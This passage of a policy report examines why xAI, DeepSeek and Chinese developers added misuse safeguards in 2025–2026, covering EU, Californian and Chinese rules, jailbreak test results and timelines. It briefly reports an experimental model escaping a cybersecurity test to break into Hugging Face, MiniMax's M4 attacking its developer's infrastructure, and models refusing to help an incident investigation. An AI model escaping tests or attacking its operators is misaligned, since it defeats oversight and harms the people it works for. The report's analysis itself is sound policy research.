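| Resisting attack, xAI against the leaders | Grok 4.5 did worse than Claude and GPT models in July 2026, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cannot be compared over time |
| Protection on DeepSeek's hosted service | Guardrails added 18.2 to 47.3 points under attack in November 2026 | Cannot be compared over time |
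| Resisting agent hijacking | CAISI tested DeepSeek in 2025 and Z.ai in 2026, with different attacks | Cannot be compared over time |
| Concordia AI's risk indices | They rose severalfold by August 2026, after a new version of the platform | Cannot be compared over time |

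## How much of the change followed from law and government pressure?

Law explains the changes in xAI's documents better than it explains how models behaved. xAI revised its safety framework close to legal deadlines and adopted legal wording, and DeepSeek's release policy repeats much of a European code that the company has not signed. But none of the rules sets a minimum rate at which models must refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Chinese companies that filtered hacking material out of their training data had no specific legal duty to do so.

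### Europe's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding binding rules on misuse. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models. Article 55, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them. Developers must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

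The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market, such as Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

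Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signing has some legal effect, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks for several things that bear on misuse:

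- **Limits:** the developer defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable.
- **Safeguards:** they have to withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model.
- **Testing:** evaluators have to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about. Independent outsiders also test the model in most cases.
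- **Reporting:** the EU's AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model. It must hear within two days if a model is involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

These requirements are stricter than DeepSeek's policy, which calls for testing a model without service guardrails but doesn't clearly require fine-tuning it for harm. However, each company still chooses its own limits. The public learns less than the regulator because a company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps people assess or reduce the risks.

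*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the other companies that had not signed.

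The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Commission needed many more technical staff to enforce them.

### California, New York and the White House

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

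The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes, is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. It includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it includes cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack on a hospital would therefore seem to fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model step by step. The EU code also covers models that make large-scale cyberattacks much easier for malicious people.

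California requires companies to follow the rules they publish but lets them decide most of the content. This may discourage companies from publishing numbers, because missing a promised refusal rate could lead to a penalty, whereas a vaguer promise would be harder to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies could only prepare for it during 2026.

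The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could give the public independent evidence of how widely SpaceXAI uses its filters, but these deadlines came too late to explain the company's earlier changes.

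| Rule | Legal force | Applies from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but affects fines under the Act | When a company signs | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
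| White House accord | Voluntary | 29 September 2026 | None |

### China's guidance and its few binding rules

China's binding rules have little to do with catastrophic misuse. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI applies only to services open to the public and excludes research and development, as Teng (2023) reported. Under a related technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought not to answer. This resembles xAI's old limit of 1 in 20, but the Chinese questions mainly concern political content and discrimination.

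China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The article directs the government to strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed obligations for companies and that the government had not published an official draft of a general AI law. In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, senior legal scholar Zhou Hui argues that the central government should have explicit authority to suspend dangerous AI development.

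China's official guidance goes further. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the country's internet regulator has held back from new binding laws and keeps its influence by updating a framework each year. The national standards committee TC260 writes the framework under the regulator's guidance. The first version, from 2024, recommended keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make such weapons.

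TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) puts more emphasis on cyberattacks. It warns that people can now launch complex attacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language. It also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. The framework calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, but makes promoting innovation its first priority.

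Moonshot and Tencent tried to address a similar problem a few weeks later by filtering their training data. However, the framework is guidance and sets no fines for companies that ignore it. Chinese companies may still follow such guidance, because it shows them what officials care about and may later require.

### What China's state-linked testers looked for

In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, also tested 15 open coding models for cyber misuse: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

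CAICT published the full results in November 2025, almost a year before any of these companies announced that it had filtered cyber data. The tests could have prompted private pressure for improvement. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so the public couldn't easily hold particular companies responsible.

CAICT did not discuss biological or chemical weapons in its accompanying report. It acknowledged that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. That could help explain why Chinese developers' measures in late 2026 mostly concerned hacking, though models' growing cyber abilities are another possible reason.

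The CAICT tests are also voluntary. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China doesn't require regular red-teaming for frontier models and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

A planned national benchmark in China could make testing more consistent. A research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build it in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will cover 31 risks and include jailbreaks. Its six main subjects are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A model could do well on most of these and still give useful help with a pathogen, so how well the benchmark tests misuse safeguards will depend on which dangerous requests the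 testers include.

Government scrutiny can also make companies less open. Digitimes reports that Chinese regulators and investors will be reluctant to accept a model that looks dangerous. Official pressure could therefore lead a developer to run more tests but publish fewer results.

### Export controls as a safeguard

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It took comments until 15 November. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, but the rest of the proposal awaited final rules.

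China's draft export controls cover biomedicine and solar power as well as AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the government would prohibit exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. These items suggest that the draft aims at least as much to protect state secrets and valuable technology as to prevent attacks by users.

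The exceptions also limit how much the controls could reduce misuse. The controls do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so someone abroad could still ask a hosted Chinese model for help with an attack. Nor do they cover technology that is already public, including open-source releases.

New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If a developer needed a licence before publishing a model's weights, officials could stop a dangerous release. But a simplified procedure may not include a serious test of the model, and the ministry expects most AI technologies to remain freely exportable.

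### How well the dates fit

xAI's documents appeared close to legal dates three times in less than a year.

| What xAI did | Date | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|
| Published its first finished framework | 20 August 2025 | EU duties began 18 days earlier |
| Published a version that it said complied with California law | 30 December 2025 | California's law took effect two days later |
| Published a version with a firmer release rule | 30 June 2026 | EU enforcement began 33 days later |

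The December case is the strongest because xAI names the law as the standard it was meeting. The August case is weaker. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July that xAI would sign, three weeks before xAI published its framework. But xAI had already missed the February deadline it accepted at Seoul and its own deadline in May, so it owed the public a framework even without the EU law.

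The June revision came shortly before xAI could face European fines, but it also came exactly six months after the previous version. xAI may have been revising its framework twice a year, so the timing near the legal deadline could be a coincidence.

Legal deadlines alone can't explain safeguards that companies had built before the laws applied, though they can explain why a company finished or revised a document. The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks before any of these Western laws applied. xAI had also published its first draft, and it had biology filters in operation by August 2025, months before California's duties began.

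In China, Moonshot announced its filtered Kimi model eight days after the ministry published draft export controls, and Tencent and Alibaba followed within a month. Moonshot almost certainly decided to filter before the draft was published, because it had to filter the data before training and had also prepared an unfiltered version for comparison.

Earlier official pressure is a more plausible explanation. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 the authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. Yet in August, Alibaba offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent published an early version of Hy4. If officials were asking companies to hold back such models, the request did not stop those releases.

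DeepSeek's policy doesn't match any of these legal dates closely. It appeared four months after EU enforcement began and 18 days after the Chinese consultation closed. An external evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned came out only eight days before the policy.

### Legal wording in company documents

xAI's December framework took its definition of catastrophe from California. Anthropic's compliance framework uses the same threshold, so the law made a leading and a lagging developer's documents more alike.

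The new definition had little visible effect on xAI's defences. The limit for biology and chemistry stayed the same, and xAI still had no limit for cyberattacks. It said only that it was working to identify critical steps in a cyberattack that it could block, as it already did for biology and chemistry.

xAI's June 2026 framework seems to owe more to the EU code. It added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four mandatory risks, and used the code's language of risk tiers and safety margins. The phrase "will only proceed" in its release rule also appears in the code's rule on the same subject. xAI had signed the safety chapter almost a year earlier, but its August and December frameworks lacked both manipulation and a firm rule of this kind.

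The same code may help explain why xAI removed its numerical limit. The code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, but it lets them give the full framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary. xAI may have kept a limit in its private framework. If so, the law gave regulators a way to check xAI's decisions but left the public with less information than before.

DeepSeek's four risk areas are even closer to the code's.

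| Risk in the EU code | Corresponding part of DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale | Large-scale cyberattacks |
| Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same six stages, for chemical and biological weapons only |
| Manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or important decision-makers |
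| Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Humans becoming unable to steer, change or shut down a model reliably |

Two companies working independently could easily choose the same four dangers, but they are much less likely to list the same six stages of weapons work in the same order. DeepSeek also follows the code in calling these dangers "systemic risks". 刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy traces them to a model's behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs, as well as to its abilities. The code lists almost the same sources.

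But DeepSeek may not have taken this wording directly from the European code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a template that any company may copy, with the four risks in nearly the same words. METR also offered an earlier version, based on a draft of the code, in simplified Chinese. The Chinese framework behind DeepSeek's red lines also covers similar dangers. DeepSeek's introduction to its policy refers to a growing body of research on these risks and does not present the policy as a way to comply with European law.

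European rules could still have influenced DeepSeek through researchers. EU policymakers hoped that companies and governments elsewhere would follow their example. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* discusses this influence as the "Brussels effect". The EU's code can also affect companies that haven't signed it when outsiders use it as a standard. The Future of Life Institute, for example, included the code's measures when it compared how companies' frameworks identify risks. But developers and researchers have also influenced lawmakers. The Seoul commitments already included danger thresholds and promises to withhold a model in 2024, a year before the EU published its code.

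DeepSeek adopted the code's list of dangers but not all the duties attached to it. The code requires independent outsiders to test most models, while DeepSeek makes such testing optional. Both use comparisons with other models to reduce a developer's obligations, but the code has stricter rules about which models qualify. Under the code, a developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. DeepSeek's levels depend only on how capable rival models are.

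The design of DeepSeek's ethics committee probably follows Chinese government rules. In 2023 the government finalised a process for ethics reviews of science and technology, including during the development of certain AI applications, according to AI Safety in China. The rules call for a committee of at least seven people with a chair and vice-chairs, which matches DeepSeek's. They also call for members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek has not guaranteed any outsider a seat.

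### Developers with and without a legal duty

If law were the main cause, the developers it covers should have changed more than the others. It is hard to establish whether the law covers DeepSeek. Its V3 model, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

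DeepSeek's later models may have passed the EU threshold. Even if they haven't, the Commission has broad scope to designate models with equivalent impact, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. DeepSeek could therefore have adopted European terms partly to prepare for duties it might face later.

| Developer | EU code | Published safety framework in March 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
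| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Draft only | Finished it in August 2025 and revised it twice |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Yes | Replaced it in April 2026 |
| Mistral | Signed all of it | No | Still none in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | Posted a policy in December 2026, which was gone from its website a day later |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No | Still none in June 2026 |

The table shows that the American companies have frameworks and Alibaba doesn't, but this is weak evidence of what the laws achieved. xAI and Meta had already published something by March 2025, before the EU or California imposed any duty, and the Chinese companies had not, so something else must have caused the original difference.

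The changes after March 2025 don't match legal pressure neatly either. Mistral, a European company, signed the whole code but still had no public framework more than a year after its Seoul deadline. Meta revised its rules without signing the code. DeepSeek, which had the least certain legal duty, went from having no framework to publishing a policy with a rule for withholding weights.

xAI is the lagging developer with the clearest legal duties, and its written rules improved the most over the whole period. Its models' behaviour was less steady. Grok 4.7 refused fewer risky biology questions in November 2026 than a month earlier, although EU enforcement had begun and California's law was in force. The fall didn't necessarily break either law, because neither specifies how often a model must refuse. Moonshot, meanwhile, gave up some of its model's hacking ability without any comparable legal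 requirement.

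## Did capability, incidents, criticism or competition explain the rest?

Growing capability fits the timing of the changes in late 2026 better than any other cause, but it doesn't explain why some developers acted while others with equally strong models did not. Criticism probably led to several disclosures. There is little evidence that customers or investors rewarded lagging developers for adding safeguards.

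### Models close to the frontier

A developer has little need for safeguards while its models are too weak to help an attacker. If that was why lagging developers waited, they would have added safeguards as their models approached the frontier, and those with the strongest models would have done so first.

The timing fits rising capability as an explanation. When Amodei criticised DeepSeek in February 2025, he also said models were not yet dangerous in that way. By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That same week, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In September, Anthropic judged that Z.ai's next model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.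 The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Mythos had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Moonshot announced its filter in October, and Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax followed within seven weeks.

The order in which the companies acted doesn't fit the capability explanation. Z.ai had the open-weight model that was best at hacking, but the company had apparently announced no comparable measure by 8 December. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was behind the best open-weight model in every area that Concordia AI tested, yet DeepSeek published the most detailed release rules. DeepSeek may have been preparing for stronger models, but if early action counts as preparation and late action as a response, almost any date would fit the explanation.

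xAI allows a better test, because its models became dangerous in biology before they did in hacking. Grok 4 outscored expert virologists in 2025, and by August xAI had filters for biology. It made cyber offence a core risk only in June 2026, when it acknowledged that frontier models could help attackers. The safeguards in each field therefore arrived roughly when the ability did. However, xAI dropped its numerical limit for biology in the same revision, and its next models were no weaker in that field.

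Capability also doesn't explain why the Chinese measures mostly concerned hacking. In November 2026 DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some biology tests but could not carry out a complete cyberattack by itself. If developers had responded only to what their models could do, more of them would have announced measures against biological misuse.

Several developers gave capability as their reason. 每日经济新闻 reports that DeepSeek introduced its policy by citing large gains in ability and growing research on the possible consequences. Tencent's statement, quoted by Reuters, refers to "potential safety risks posed by advanced cyber and biological capabilities". These explanations are plausible, but a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's capability.

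DeepSeek's levels and Moonshot's aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" both make safeguards depend on how capable a model is compared with others. This makes sense for a company that wants to avoid adding to the danger, but it would also suit one that mainly wants to avoid blame, since critics usually look first at whoever released the most dangerous model.

### Attacks and accidents

If incidents were the cause, developers should have tightened their safeguards soon afterwards, and against the same kind of harm. The main incidents before the autumn measures involved hacking. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used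 a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

These incidents could explain why developers concentrated on hacking, but their timing supports that explanation less well. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Alibaba offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent published its early version of Hy4. The break-in may still have influenced models then in training. The South Korean breaches probably came too late to influence Moonshot, which would have had about four weeks to filter its data, train a model in the three-trillion-parameter class and compare it with an unfiltered version.

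The Hugging Face incident also gave developers a reason not to restrict their models. American models refused to help the platform investigate, so it turned to a Chinese one. In *Hugging Face attack*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) took this as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer. A developer that agreed might have kept information about attacks in its training data to help defenders.

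Tencent had its own incident in October. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that agents Tencent used to test other companies' models behaved unexpectedly while browsing the web and searched for information on an Alibaba-owned mapping service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised to tighten control over its agents' internet access and monitor them more closely. Those steps address the incident, but removing exploit code from Hy4's training data would not have prevented it.

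DeepSeek published its policy about two months after the South Korean breaches. Reuters also mentioned the announcement alongside AI-related warnings about encryption from late November, but DeepSeek could hardly have written a 12-page policy and set up an ethics committee in the few days after those warnings. They might have affected when it published the policy, but they probably didn't prompt it to write one.

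MiniMax provides the clearest link between an incident and a response. During training and evaluation, M4 attacked the company's infrastructure, and Ma reports that this led MiniMax to strengthen its internal security. But the attack also demonstrated what M4 could do, so it supports the capability explanation equally well.

### Criticism, rankings and peer review

A company that cares about its reputation should respond to criticism mainly where outsiders can see the result. xAI's response to complaints about Grok 4 fits this expectation. In July 2025 Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had called the lack of a safety report "reckless". Grok had also drawn attention that month by praising Adolf Hitler. xAI published Grok 4's model card and its finished framework 34 days after Nolan's article.

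Marks worked for a competitor, but he was right that xAI had published no report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, the criticism may have changed what xAI disclosed more than what it tested. The criticism is also a better explanation for the model card than for the framework, which was already overdue.

The evidence is stronger for *Nature*, because the journal linked DeepSeek's safety report to its referees' criticism. According to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), news of the publication trended on Chinese social media, where people celebrated DeepSeek as the first large language model company to pass peer review. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, thought this recognition might encourage other Chinese companies to disclose more, provided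 they wanted to publish in leading journals.

Few developers seem to have responded to that incentive. Three months later, DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 had no comparable safety section. A year after the *Nature* paper, SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers still rarely published safety results. Peer review can make a company answer specific questions about a model, but most developers can release models without submitting a paper to a journal.

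Public rankings had a weaker effect. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI and Z.ai, which had both received low grades in July, were sharing more information than before. But Z.ai still published no safety framework, and xAI stopped answering the institute's survey in 2026. The institute's own *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) associates the fuller frameworks from xAI and others with approaching legal deadlines.

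Chinese companies also faced less public pressure at home, where CAICT anonymised most of its test results. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a field report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not an independent research priority. A company with that attitude would probably respond more to its regulator than to a foreign ranking.

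Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count on 9 October 2026, 15 days before Moonshot announced its filter. That was almost certainly too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model, but the count may have encouraged companies to disclose more. Tencent and DeepSeek later promised to publish safety information with their models, which would address the gap SemiAnalysis found.

### Buyers, investors and foreign markets

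Safeguards could help a company commercially if customers preferred protected models, investors valued the company more highly, or foreign governments gave it better access to their markets. There is little evidence that lagging developers gained any of these advantages.

The House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites lower prices, customisation and the ability to run a model on one's own machines. Neither source lists misuse safeguards among the reasons for adoption.

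Chinese models were already popular before the measures of late 2026. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace that August were Chinese and open-weight. Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model was an unusual case with a defensive purpose, but it shows that weaker restrictions can attract a customer.

Investors backed Z.ai although it had missed its Seoul deadline for a safety framework. According to CAISI, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, with a market value of $7 billion. Investors might have paid more for a company with better safeguards, so the listing doesn't show that they were indifferent to safety. Sarah Sun said that publishing risk assessments helps companies raise money, but she was talking about OpenAI and Anthropic, not the lagging developers.

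Foreign market access is a more plausible motive. Asia Society found that Chinese companies complained mainly about export controls and America's Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Removal from the list was the goodwill gesture they most often requested. Zhipu, now Z.ai, is on the list and so had an unusually strong reason to reassure Washington, but it was not among the companies that announced new restrictions. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese models and penalizing companies that copy American ones, which suggests that better safeguards alone would not win Washington's approval.

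Developers can also have commercial reasons to restrict a model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers have been losing heavily and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The need for revenue would explain Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed as well as concern about misuse would.

### Copying rivals and sharing advisers

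Developers copied one another's methods. Singer (2025) found wording from the Seoul commitments in the Chinese industry's December 2024 promises. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek based some of the adversarial tests for its R1 safety report on an Anthropic framework. MiniMax's plan to reserve some of M4's abilities for selected institutions resembles Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

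It is harder to show that developers copied one another's decisions to act. Tencent announced its filter 11 days after Moonshot, and Alibaba followed 12 days later. Neither had time to filter its own data and train a large model after Moonshot's announcement, so both had probably started before it. Moonshot's example could have encouraged them to publicise their filters. The similarity of the filters suggests a common cause or private contact between the companies.

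The same problem arises with DeepSeek and the American leaders. 刘 compares DeepSeek's policy with two announcements made in the fifteen days before it. On 18 November OpenAI described its risk controls and said it had paused training of an internal model to meet safety standards. On 30 November Amodei proposed limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. DeepSeek more likely drew on the leaders' older frameworks than on either announcement.

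Shared advisers had a clearer influence, at least on what policies contained. DeepSeek's red lines come from a framework that Concordia AI helped write. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro probably didn't prompt DeepSeek's policy, since DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and may have planned it together with the policy. Concordia AI also worked with Z.ai on guidance for open-weight models, but Z.ai announced no restriction of its own.

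xAI had advisers in common with other developers too. SecureBio helped it choose which biology requests to block and also tests OpenAI's models. This helps explain why xAI's safeguards resemble the leaders' in that field, but not why xAI introduced them in 2025.

### The order of events

The table lists the main steps with the events that came closest before them, including legal dates where they matter.

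| Date | Developer | Step | Nearest preceding events | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Finished its framework and published Grok 4's card | Criticism of Grok 4 in July; EU duties from 2 August | Biology was its greatest concern |
| 17 September 2025 | DeepSeek | Published a safety report on R1 | Criticism from *Nature*'s referees | Sharing models openly creates risks of misuse |
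| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Revised its framework | California had passed a law due to take effect two days later | It was complying with that law |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Added cyber offence and a firmer release rule | GLM-5.2 and the Five Eyes warning, both in June | Frontier models could already help attackers |
| 24 October 2026 | Moonshot | Filtered cyber data from training | South Korean breaches; disclosure count on 9 October; draft export controls on 16 October | It aimed not to extend the frontier of cyber capability |
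| 4 November 2026 | Tencent | Kept only defensive security data | Its agents' behaviour in October; Moonshot's announcement | Advanced cyber and biological abilities posed risks |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Filtered attack data and kept the weights closed | Tencent's announcement | It wanted to limit its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek | Posted its release policy | House report on 20 November; Concordia AI's evaluation; encryption warnings | Models had become much more capable, and research pointed to systemic risks |
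| By 8 December 2026 | MiniMax | Restricted some of M4's abilities | M4's attack on its infrastructure; DeepSeek's policy | Tests had revealed severe hacking abilities |

The timing doesn't show whether capability, incidents or official pressure caused the Chinese measures, because all three increased between June and October 2026. More capable models also made serious attacks easier, and the attacks gave officials more reason to press the companies. Records of when Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each decided to filter their data would help. A decision in May, for instance, would rule out the summer's incidents as a cause, while one in August would leave all three explanations open.

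The dates can't show whether xAI's framework of August 2025 resulted from criticism, European law or the company's own missed deadline. They also can't show whether the Chinese companies influenced one another privately before Moonshot's announcement.

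## What does the record imply for the view that commercial incentives produce safety?

Commercial incentives explain some of what the lagging developers did, but by December 2026 those incentives had not produced adequate protection against misuse. Customers have some reason to want models that refuse blunt requests, but there is little sign that they pay for protection against skilled attackers. Public criticism and law gave some companies stronger incentives, mostly to write documents.

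### The argument for optimism

Some of the best-known advocates of the view that commercial incentives produce safety run Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said in 2024 that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money", as Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "race to the top" in which Anthropic would publicly limit what it released, rivals would feel pressure to do the same, and governments would eventually turn the practice into law. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of customers in December 2025, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" at an event covered in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared reporting a model's weaknesses to a carmaker releasing its crash tests.

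The reasoning behind these statements runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with power over a developer's income rewards safer models or punishes less safe ones.
2. The reward is worth more than the safeguards cost, including any sales they lose.
3. Developers want the income, so they add the safeguards.
4. Rivals have to match them or lose business.
5. Therefore, developers will make their systems adequately safe.

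Optimists disagree about whether the rewards for safety come from customers, from the public and the courts, or from governments that change the rules of the market.

### Customers who pay for safety

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes the best commercial evidence. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and many felt its Claude models' guardrails were harder to bypass. A Salesforce manager said customers in finance and health care had urged his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

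But Kahn also reports that Claude won business largely because it was better at tasks such as coding, which is why the design company Figma chose it. Customers cared about price too, and an IBM executive said that a product built only on Claude would probably have cost too much. Anthropic's sales therefore can't show how much anyone paid for safety.

Much of what businesses call safety is reliability, meaning that a model follows instructions, keeps secrets and rarely invents facts. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that constraints are often what make a model valuable. An "alignment tax" is the ability or money lost by making a model safe, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that safety work could instead produce a net gain. A net gain is plausible for reliability. But Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, advise governments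 and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the work that reduces accidents or misuse. Their advice makes most sense if commercial demand would leave some of that work undone.

Business customers gain something from misuse safeguards. A bank has a reason to want a model that refuses obvious requests, because a screenshot of its chatbot giving a customer instructions for a weapon would embarrass it. That risk gives it much less reason to pay for protection against an expert who uses a separate account, and no reason to care about weights that someone else downloads.

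### Scandals, lawsuits and rules

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), which is mainly about keeping control of superhuman AI, Aschenbrenner argued that pressure for safety would come from society as a whole. He expected frightening demonstrations or attacks to provoke an intense reaction from journalists, employees and governments. A developer that couldn't show its system was safe might then not be allowed to deploy it, so safety research would become commercially valuable.

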